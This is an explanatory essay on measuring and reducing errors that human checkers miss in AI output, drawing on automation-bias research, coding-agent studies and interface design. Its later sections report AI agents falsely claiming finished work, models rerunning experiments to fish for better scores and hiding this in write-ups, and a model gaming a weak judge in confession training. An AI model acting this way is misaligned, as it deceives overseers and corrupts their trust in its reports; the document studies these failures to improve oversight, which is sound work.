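real errors caught ÷ detection rate = 80 ÷ 0.4 = 200

They have therefore missed about 120 real errors. But with only 50 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 28% to 54%, which puts the total number of real errors, caught and missed, between about 150 and 290.

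The company should not tell managers which budgets contain planted errors, and it should keep a list of the errors so that someone can remove them all before any budget goes out. It can't run the same test on the flat owners, because it would have to send them false bills.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted subtle errors in correct answers in four ways: swapping a cause with its effect, deleting an essential detail, replacing a name or number with a related one, or reversing a logical condition. In a budget, the company could change £140,000 to £40,000, or delete the note that a quotation excludes scaffolding. A second person should confirm that each change makes the document wrong. People who checked a sample of the researchers' altered answers found that 92% of the answers to technical questions were clearly wrong, but only 59% of the answers to creative writing requests were.

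The mix of errors has a large effect on the result. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems review them. The models had caught nearly all of an easier first set, so Litvak made the errors harder, partly by deleting information. The best system then caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Deletions are harder to notice than wrong numbers because the reviewer has to remember what should be on the page.

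Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested a system built by their employer, Numberz.ai, that answers questions from a database and withholds answers it rates as unreliable. When they planted errors in correct answers, checks by an AI judge withheld 70–90% of the altered answers. But the system's overall score withheld only 43.7% of answers with real errors.

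One of their illustrations suggests why. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical, and the system counts the rows that name the state in the location column. It answers 2, but the true number is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. The query is valid and the arithmetic is right, so nothing else in the answer contradicts the mistake, as something usually does when an error is planted.

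If the managers catch real errors only half as often as planted ones, their detection rate for real errors is 20% and the total is 400 errors rather than 200. The company can make the test more realistic by copying mistakes that it discovered late. Even these will be relatively easy to catch, because someone did eventually find the originals. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one AI agent system, notes that its records contain only failures that were eventually detected.

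The test should include correct documents too, since a manager who rejected every budget would catch every planted error. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and one system made 704 comments to catch 66 errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) examined both missed errors and false alarms. It planted 90 mistakes in 15 AI papers to see how many an AI checker would catch, and separately had people examine 316 problems the checker had flagged in published papers.

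### Compare two channels

A company with two separate ways of finding errors can also estimate the total without planting any. Biologists use this method to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

Suppose an energy supplier uses AI to answer questions about bills. In three months, customers' complaints reveal 120 wrong answers. An audit of answers from the same months finds 200, and 15 of these are also among the complaints. Complaints therefore caught 15 of the audit's 200 errors, or 7.5%. If they caught 7.5% of all errors, the total is 120 ÷ 0.075, or 1,600. In general:

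estimated total = (errors from channel A × errors from channel B) ÷ errors found by both

The supplier knows of only 305 different errors (120 + 200 − 15), so the estimate implies that both channels missed nearly 1,300 others.

The result is imprecise because only 15 errors appear in both. A common correction for small overlaps, the *Chapman estimator*, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It gives about 1,520, with a 95% interval from roughly 870 to 2,170.

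*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which uses related methods to estimate deaths in Gaza, lists four assumptions behind the simple formula. The total must not change between the two counts, every case must have the same chance of being caught, the channels must be independent, and cases must be matched across the lists without error.

The supplier can reduce errors caused by matching and timing. If a customer complains "my bill is wrong" and the auditor records "used last year's tariff", someone must recognise that both describe the same answer. If staff overlooked five matches, the true overlap is 20 and the simple estimate drops from 1,600 to 1,200. The supplier should also audit the original answers. If staff correct an answer after a complaint and the auditors see only the corrected version, the overlap will be too small and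 the estimate too high.

Independence is harder to achieve, because errors that are hard for customers to notice are often hard for auditors to notice too. For example, the supplier's system might actually have made 2,000 errors, half obvious and half subtle.

| | Errors | Caught by complaints | Caught by audit | Caught by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 180 (18%) | 18 |
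| Subtle | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) | 0.4 |
| Total | 2,000 | 120 | 200 | 18.4 |

The channels are independent within each row, but both mostly catch obvious errors, so they overlap more than they would by chance. The formula gives 120 × 200 ÷ 18.4, or about 1,300, which misses 700 of the errors. If *p* and *q* are the average shares that the two channels catch, and *c* is the covariance between an error's chances of being caught by each, then approximately:

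estimated total = true total × *pq* ÷ (*pq* + *c*)

When the same errors are easy to detect through both channels, *c* is positive and the estimate is too low. In this example, *p* is 0.06, *q* is 0.10 and *c* is 0.0032.

The estimate is even further off if neither channel can catch some of the errors. Suppose there are 1,600 errors that both channels can catch, and the supplier gets its original counts of 120, 200 and 15. If there are also 3,000 wrong answers that look right to both customers and auditors, the true total is 4,600, but the three counts and the estimate of 1,600 stay the same.

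*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) reports two automatic searches of 2,000 prediction markets, which flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 in common. These counts give a Chapman estimate of about 91. Because the searches probably tend to miss the same markets, the paper uses the estimate to diagnose how the searches fail, not as a true total.

The supplier can reduce the problem by choosing channels that work differently. Auditors who only reread the AI's answers may find the same wrong tariff as plausible as the customers did. Recalculating a random sample of bills from the meter readings would catch that error however convincing the answer sounded, but would miss an answer that gave the right bill without mentioning a discount for customers in hardship. The supplier could test whether the auditors notice such omissions by deleting the discount from some correct answers and adding those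 answers to the audit.

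## Predict which errors a human checker will miss

A detection rate from planted errors averages over many kinds of error. Managers who catch 40% of the wrong figures in draft budgets may catch nearly every roof priced at £14 and hardly any wrongly priced at a plausible £40,000. A company that knows which errors its checkers tend to miss can add another check for those. Psychologists have spent decades measuring what people miss when they supervise automatic equipment, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. A company with no data of its own can use their findings to make a reasonable guess about which errors its checkers will miss.

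### Missed problems and wrong advice

An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automation did not point it out. A *commission error* is following wrong advice from the automation despite available information that contradicts it. Suppose a program highlights doubtful figures in the draft budgets. If it fails to highlight the £40,000 and the manager skips that line, she makes an omission error. If it recommends changing a correct £140,000 to £40,000, and she does so even though she has the contractor's quotations open, she makes a commission error.

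*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for information oneself, which leads to both kinds of error. *Complacency* is the related habit of watching an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured how often students made each kind of error in a simplified flight simulator. The 80 students steered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told this half that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

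Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The aid still improved the students' overall score. Subtracting their score on the 88 events the aid handled correctly from their total shows where they gained and lost.

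| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 | −6.19 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The students are better off with the aid if every event matters equally, but worse off if a mistake on one of the 12 events does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the others (11.18 ÷ 6.19). The true break-even point is probably somewhat higher, because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even a wrong one. A company that looks only at average accuracy would miss this trade-off.

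The students underestimated the aid's reliability but relied on it anyway. It announced 94% of events, while their average guess was about 81%. Asking checkers whether they trust an AI system may therefore reveal little about how closely they check it. The students were undergraduates earning course credit, with nothing at stake in the simulated flight, and professionals might have looked at the gauges more often.

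Skitka's students erred more often when advice was wrong (65% of cases) than when it was missing (41%). *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) tested the difference more directly. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process control system using an aid that worked perfectly for several trials before failing for the first time. When it failed, one group got wrong advice and another got none. Both groups did worse than when the aid was working, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Missing advice mainly slowed people down.

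A likely reason is that people who expect advice notice when none arrives and start diagnosing the fault themselves. Wrong advice gives them a reason to stop looking. People who check generative AI may therefore have trouble noticing its errors, since a chatbot asked for a budget will nearly always produce one, even if it is wrong.

The milder result for missing advice doesn't apply to a detail left out of an answer, such as a note about scaffolding in a budget. A manager reading that budget is more like Skitka's students, who got no sign that the aid had missed an event. Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids indicate when their confidence is low, which is one of several kinds of display designers can use to help people detect errors.

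### Steady reliability and other work to do

The same error can be easy or hard to catch depending on what else the checker is doing. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people spend four half-hour sessions in a flight simulator. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine dealt with malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

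People caught 33% of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people caught about 97% of the failures whether or not the reliability varied, so the failures were not hard to see.

A company that tests its managers with planted errors should therefore insert them during normal work. If managers set aside a quiet afternoon to read budgets, their detection rate may be close to the 97%, but it may be much lower on an ordinary day, with tenants on the phone and invoices to approve. The managers' usual situation is also more like the constant condition than the varying one, because an AI system's error rate probably stays fairly steady between updates.

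Malfunctions in these experiments were frequent compared with errors in a good AI system. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. People who also had to steer and manage fuel were worse at noticing this failure than people who watched for engine malfunctions under manual control. More of them noticed it when it happened in the first ten minutes than when it happened in the last ten. People who only had to monitor the automation noticed the failure equally well early and late.

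*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, found complacency in both novices and experts when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. A company therefore can't assume that twenty years of approving budgets will make its managers catch more errors.

The cruise ship Royal Majesty provides an example from outside the laboratory. It left Bermuda for Boston at about midday on 9 June 1995, with its autopilot steering by GPS. Shortly after departure the GPS receiver lost the satellite signals (Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn, 2003), and investigators later found that the antenna had separated from its cable. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading. These estimates drift because wind and currents push a ship sideways, but the autopilot followed them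 for about a day and a half.

On the evening of 10 June the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt.

The officers had evidence that the position was wrong. The ship carried a second receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system that does not use satellites, and after the grounding, a plot from its data gave the true position. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*, a lookout reported high red lights and later "blue and white water dead ahead", and the second officer acted on neither report. The captain asked twice whether anyone had sighted an expected buoy, and both times the answer was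 yes. Nobody told him about the red lights. He checked the chart and the programmed track, then left the bridge.

The voyage began with an omission error, when nobody noticed that the receiver had lost its signal. By the last evening it had become more like a commission error, because the officers kept to the programmed track even though the lookout's reports contradicted it. They could see the output, had a standard to compare it with, and had a colleague telling them that something was wrong. These conditions make it possible to catch a mistake, but someone still has to make the comparison.

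### Obvious errors and trust

People judge automation partly by how easy its errors are to spot. Two experiments tested this with an aid for detecting targets. In the first, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. People who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials. In the second, one group's aid erred only on difficult trials, and another's on both easy and difficult ones. Errors on easy trials again made people mistrust the aid on difficult trials, and they performed worse overall as a result. It mattered little whether the aid missed a target or gave a false alarm.

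What is difficult for a person need not be difficult for a machine, but the mistrust is understandable. Someone who sees the aid miss a target she could spot at once may conclude that it must be even worse at the hard ones, which would be a sound conclusion about a human colleague.

A developer who removes only the obvious errors may therefore increase people's trust in a system that still makes all its hidden ones. Suppose an AI drafts budgets that sometimes price a roof at £14 and sometimes at £40,000, and both prices are wrong but only the first is obviously so. When the manager sees a £14 roof, she remembers that the figures can be nonsense and checks the rest against the contractor's quotations. Once the developer has fixed the £14 roofs, she has less reason to check, but there are as many £40,000 roofs as before.

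This consequence is an inference, because the experiments compared people who used different aids and did not follow one group while somebody repaired its system. The extra trust was also useful there, because people who mistrusted the aid did worse. Whether trust helps depends on how well the checker would do alone. A manager who cannot read Polish loses nothing by trusting the translation of a Polish contract, since she could not have found its errors herself, but in the roof example she could have checked by comparing two numbers.

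Failures also seem to affect people more than successes do. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-finding aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure they had seen. Failures affected trust, complacency and automation bias more than correct recommendations did. If so, even occasional visible failures may help considerably to keep people checking, and fixing those failures removes that effect.

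No sensible developer would leave obvious faults in a system for this purpose, because those faults harm people too. Planted errors might have a similar effect without the harm.

### Fewer missed errors, but a larger share missed

Removing obvious errors lowers a checker's detection rate even if the checker works exactly as before. Suppose an AI makes eight obvious errors and two subtle ones in every 100 draft budgets, and managers catch 70% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. If the developer then removes all eight obvious errors, the managers' overall detection rate falls from 60% to 20%.

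| Per 100 budgets | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10 | 2 |
| Caught by the managers | 6 (5.6 obvious, 0.4 subtle) | 0.4 |
| Missed by the managers | 4 (2.4 obvious, 1.6 subtle) | 1.6 |
| Share caught | 60% | 20% |
| Share missed | 40% | 80% |

Missed errors fall from 4 to 1.6, so the flat owners are better off. But the managers now miss 80% of errors, up from 40%, so the company should rely on them less than it did. Quoting only the first figure makes the arrangement sound safer than it is, while the second alone makes the improvement sound like a failure.

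The errors that the company hears about fall even faster, from 6 per 100 budgets to 0.4. Judging by these reports, the new version looks 15 times as reliable, but it is actually five times as reliable. The errors that reach the owners fall by a factor of only 2.5.

The managers' work has also become duller. They used to find an error in about every 17 budgets, and now they find one in every 250. After a few months of this they may stop looking carefully, but in this example the damage would be limited, because even if they caught nothing, 2 errors per 100 budgets would reach the owners instead of the original 4. In general, if a new version makes fewer errors in total than people used to miss, they will miss fewer than before, however careless they become.

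A smaller improvement can increase the number of missed errors. If a version makes five errors per 100 budgets and the managers catch 10% of them, they miss 4.5, compared with 4 at first. The total can also grow because people use a better system more. If the company uses the version that leaves 1.6 missed errors per 100 budgets to draft three times as many budgets, 4.8 errors reach the owners for every 4 that did before.

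These counts weight all errors equally, whether a misspelt street name or a missing £100,000, so a company should count the expensive errors separately.

### Checking the work of coding agents

Agents often give users finished work and some sign that it is correct, such as a list of passed tests. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, examined how well people check such work. Each of their 36 participants used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. On the last two, it contained a *silent defect*, an error that passed the checks. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

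Participants readily identified the visible failures, since they could not hand in a task until the checks passed. They had much more trouble with the silent defects, fixing 28 of 71 (39%) and recognising four others without managing to fix them.

Participants who missed a defect usually did not suspect it. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first of two rounds was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. A company that asked its checkers to send on only the work they felt unsure about would have missed most of these defects.

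Whether participants fixed an error depended heavily on the kind of error. In one task, the agent's program for adding up members' charges ignored refunds, and nine of 12 participants fixed it. In another, a program that merged overlapping class times also merged classes that ran back to back, and only one of 12 participants fixed that. Both errors are simple to describe, but anyone testing a billing program is likely to think of refunds, whereas finding the other error requires a test in which one class ends exactly when the next begins. Average confidence was above 4 on both tasks.

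Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company should choose checkers who know the subject over those who just use AI a lot. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own skill.

Participants took at least one step beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases the extra steps, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code, were too general to help much. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they did not see what it meant. A log showing that somebody reviewed the code would look much the same in all these cases.

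Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so the difference does not show that slower checking would catch twice as many defects. Very short reviews may still be a useful warning sign.

The experiment also suggests that a visible failure may have kept people alert only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when there was one correct task in between. If the effect does fade this fast, planting an error once a month will do little to keep a checker careful, although it will still measure her detection rate. But only six people had the correct task in between, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible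 failure than on those that came before one.

Telling people what they had missed may work better. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. They fixed more mainly because they aimed their tests better and understood the results. There was no comparison group without feedback, so practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

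The 39% applies only to these planted defects in short exercises. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more. Interviews with working developers show what people do when the code matters.

### The shortcuts that developers use

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents. Before the agent wrote anything, developers set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete. They also worked out a plan with the agent and divided large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and did most of their checking afterwards.

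Reading all the code afterwards is slow, partly because the developers did not write it. If the agent fixes one fault, it may also change something else, so the developers feel they have to review everything again. They therefore take shortcuts, and each shortcut suggests which errors they will miss. The right-hand column of the table is a prediction, because the interviews did not measure missed errors.

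| Shortcut | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | Steps that the agent skipped or carried out differently |
| Treat passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Faults in anything the tests do not cover |
| Skim the changes and the agent's summary | Small wrong details, and things that should be there but are missing |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Errors that only a specialist would recognise |

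The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues supports the second prediction, because every silent defect in it had passed the checks. The developers knew that this shortcut depends on good tests. One suggested that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. But someone would still have to notice that no test covers two classes that run back to back.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". The review was thorough and the developer had full access to the code, but they had a weak standard to judge it by. A company that requires line-by-line review should also ask whether the reviewer knows the language.

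Another developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when their answers were similar. Agreement is weaker evidence if both agents learned from much the same data, because they may make the same mistake, just as customers and auditors may both accept the same wrong tariff.

Several of these developers let agents run freely on prototypes but reviewed code for larger systems strictly, and one read and approved every line, so it would be unfair to call them careless. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than people can read. Their participants were experienced users, and 12 worked for the same company as the researchers. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they could skip watching them work. Reviewing only the final result is riskier when an agent works for hours and an early mistake affects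 everything after it.

Designers should ask checkers how they really review, and plant errors that their shortcuts would miss. If the managers of the apartment buildings check only that each column adds up to its total, the company should plant a wrong figure in a column that still adds up.

### Is complacency an explanation?

Some researchers object to the concept of complacency itself. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used it as their main example of a *folk model*, an everyday notion that people treat as a scientific explanation. They argued that the word only replaces one label with another, and that scientists should instead break the idea down into things they can measure. They also argued that no evidence could refute a folk model, and that people easily apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

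The official explanation for the Royal Majesty's grounding is open to this objection. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, lists the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system as part of the probable cause, along with failings by the company. If the only evidence of overreliance is that the ship ran aground, overreliance cannot also explain the grounding. A more informative account would include how often the officers compared the two receivers and what the display showed when the satellite signal failed.

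In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to this paper and a related one. They defended the concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and *situation awareness*, which is roughly a person's grasp of what is happening around her. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and self-reports, and that many experiments have done so. They also argued that the three are distinct from performance and that evidence can refute claims about them. If that is right, the explanation need not be circular, because a researcher can measure trust before the automation fails, predict who will miss the failure, and then test whether the prediction was correct.

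The experiments described above give each side some support. People's reported attitudes were a poor guide to what they did. Skitka's students underrated an aid that they kept following, and in the coding experiment, people who missed a defect were about as confident as those who fixed it. This supports Dekker and Hollnagel's proposal to study performance and pay less attention to uncertain states of mind. But in the target experiments, easy errors changed how people treated the aid's answers on other trials, which is hard to describe without some idea of trust.

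A company can predict what its checkers will miss without settling the dispute, because the difference between catching 33% and 82% of failures is the same whatever its cause is called. The company can record the type of each planted error, how busy the checker was and how long ago she last found a mistake, then see which of these go with a low detection rate. A manager does harm by using the word "complacency" to blame the checker while leaving her workload unchanged.

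Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) later broadened their criticism in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, which contrasts work as imagined, or how people assume somebody does a job, with work as done. A rule that a manager reviews every budget describes work as imagined. In practice she may spend two minutes on each one and open the quotations only when a price surprises her. Predicting her errors requires knowing how she actually does the review.

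They also argue that engineers wrongly treat variation in how people work as a defect, when systems often work only because people depart from the plan. They cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described the irony that an organisation installs automation because it does a job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. Making every checker follow the same procedure would not resolve this and could remove useful habits. A manager who followed a checklist might confirm that the roof budget had a price, a date and a correct total, and approve the £40,000. One who ignored the checklist and rang the roofer to ask about scaffolding would probably learn the real price.

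## Design the system so that its errors show

A company can also help its checkers by changing what the system shows them. The manager who approves a £40,000 roof sees only a column of figures. If the draft showed the contractor's quotation beside each price, she could notice a wrong price without ringing anyone.

In *Coffee Cups in the Cockpit*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1992) argued that automation causes trouble mainly because it gives people too little feedback about what it is doing. In one of his examples, a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. This pulled the plane to the right, and the autopilot steadily steered against the pull. The crew had noticed a problem with the engine and were starting to identify it when the autopilot reached the limit of its control. The plane rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the pilots recovered it. Norman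 thought the autopilot should have signalled early that the plane kept pulling right, even without identifying the cause, and warned the crew again as it neared its limit.

In another of Norman's cases, fuel leaked from one wing and the autopilot kept the plane level by turning the control wheel. When Norman watched two pilots deal with the same leak in a NASA simulator, neither noticed the wheel turning in front of them, even though a chart clipped to it tilted too. Norman noticed, but he was looking for it and had nothing else to do.

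Norman concluded that a person should be either in control all the time or in continual communication with the automation. He thought the worst arrangement was probably automatic control with no communication. An agent that works alone for an hour and then sends a one-line confirmation comes close to this.

### Five design choices

The table applies Norman's advice to the apartment budget.

| Design choice | What the budget system does | Error this can expose |
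|---|---|---|
| Stop instead of guessing | Leaves the roof price blank if it cannot read the quotation | An invented figure |
| State assumptions | Notes that it assumed the price includes scaffolding | A choice the manager would have made differently |
| Show what changed | Shows last year's figure beside each new one | An unexpected or unrequested change |
| Link claims to sources | Opens the quotation at the line with the price | A misread figure |
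| Report what was not done | Lists two quotations it never opened | A missing cost |

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) shows what can happen without these features. In the first of its three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Participants noticed this in three of the six cases. If the agent had stopped and reported the missing price, they would have known in all six.

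The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents can get a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

In another task, the agent's log recorded three items added to a restaurant order, but the browser showed only two. The participant believed the log. A system that shows what changed should therefore check the actual order after the agent finishes, because a list based on the agent's log will repeat the log's mistakes.

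These features take up people's time. An agent that stopped at every small uncertainty would take longer than doing the job by hand, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every decision would overburden users. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to stop when a wrong guess would cause a serious problem and list its smaller guesses as assumptions. The budget system could stop when it can't read the price of a roof, but for light bulbs it could assume the usual price and note that it did.

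### A better display that caught no more errors

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. A flowchart showed the steps in order. A cited summary linked phrases to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct.

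When the answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. They took almost nine minutes per task with the specification, compared with about six and a half with the others. Each display was used for different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this misplaced trust, because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried out each step properly. Seeing evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed support for every criterion they could think of.

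For the final study, the researchers combined the specification with the agent's full record. Clicking a requirement highlighted the relevant text and screenshot, and symbols showed whether the agent had met, contradicted or been unable to confirm each requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong. The table below shows how many errors participants caught and how many correct answers they rejected, calculated from the study's published averages.

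| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught 54% of the errors with either display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display only because people accepted two correct answers that had been rejected with the original. They found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but when they missed one, they were more confident in their mistake. With so few cases, the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is only just larger than chance would easily explain.

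The ticks may have caused some of this misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own record, so it showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

The study may understate what a good display can do. Participants could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have narrowed the gap between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. Still, the study provides no evidence that a company's checkers would catch more errors if it copied the new display.

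### When the agent's report hides the failure

Suppose an agent has to update invoices for twenty flats and stops after seventeen. If it reports that three are left, the clerk can finish the job, but if it reports that all the invoices are up to date, it hides the failure and she has no reason to check.

Coding agents make false reports like this often enough that researchers have classified them. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69% of the unfaithful claims overstated how well the task had gone. The largest group of these, 110 claims, described unfinished work as complete. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its code and reported that it was done. But it had put the code in the wrong place, so the proposed change the user wanted updated was still the old version.

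In another case, a security tool showed only 100 results. The agent raised the default limit to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. But the page still requested 100 results at a time, which overrode the new default. A user who trusted the report could have read a full page of findings without suspecting that there were more.

An agent's admission of failure seems to be more reliable than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, compared the agents' final reports with records of their work. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. Six of the nine came from building tasks, and in four of those six, the agent claimed that code worked or had passed a check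 when it had never run the final version of that code.

A company can prevent that last problem by running the tests automatically after the agent's final edit and showing the result separately from the agent's report. For the invoices, it could count how many files changed. Neither check depends on the agent's honesty, though both can miss errors.

The problem is harder in research, where a report can mislead without containing a false sentence. The research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as a recent one designed by humans that they had not seen. Both struggled to make progress and instead reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would produce better scores (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Fable 5's notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up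 mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns at all.

If a method has no effect and its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. If the report leaves out the other nine runs, even an expert reader will take this for an improvement. She needs a list of every run, generated by the computer that ran them.

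Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier work they relied on, and described the models' methods in detail even though those methods did little. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The effect on oversight is the same in each case, because a person had to check every result.

These examples do not show how often ordinary users get a false report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the misalignment episodes, not of all sessions. People who use agents for long, hard tasks that are difficult to check tend to complain most about overstated work, while someone who asks for a short program with good tests may rarely see it.

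Using one AI to review another's work can help, but a persuasive summary may mislead the reviewer as it would a person. Reports can also pass through several agents before a person reads them. Anthropic has acknowledged that its model Opus 5 can repeat claims from the agents working under it without checking them. A reviewing agent should therefore get the original request and the finished files, with instructions to look for specific faults such as skipped steps or invented data.

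### Training a model to confess

Developers can also train models to report their own faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that asks a model for a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The training works as follows:

1. The model answers a request, and the answer earns a reward for qualities such as correctness, style and helpfulness.
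2. A further message asks the model to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties.
3. A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty.
4. That score affects only the confession. The answer keeps its original reward, whatever the model admits.

Because of the last step, a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honesty should also earn more reward than lying. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests with a fake solution, so faking earns more reward on average. The model could then lie in its confession too, and perhaps fool the judge of the confession half of the time. But an honest confession can point to the exact lines that trick the tests,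 which the judge can easily verify. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half of the time, confessing earns more reward than lying.

An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the judge often accepted it. As training continued, the judge caught fewer of these failures in the main answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model came to report nearly all of its failures in them.

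OpenAI reports a 4.4% chance, across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, that the model broke its instructions and then did not confess. This appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of faults that the model admitted depends on how often it misbehaved. It would have admitted about 91% of its faults if it broke instructions in half of its responses (1 − 4.4 ÷ 50), but only 56% if it broke them in 10%. These figures may not apply to ordinary work, where nobody is trying to provoke the model.

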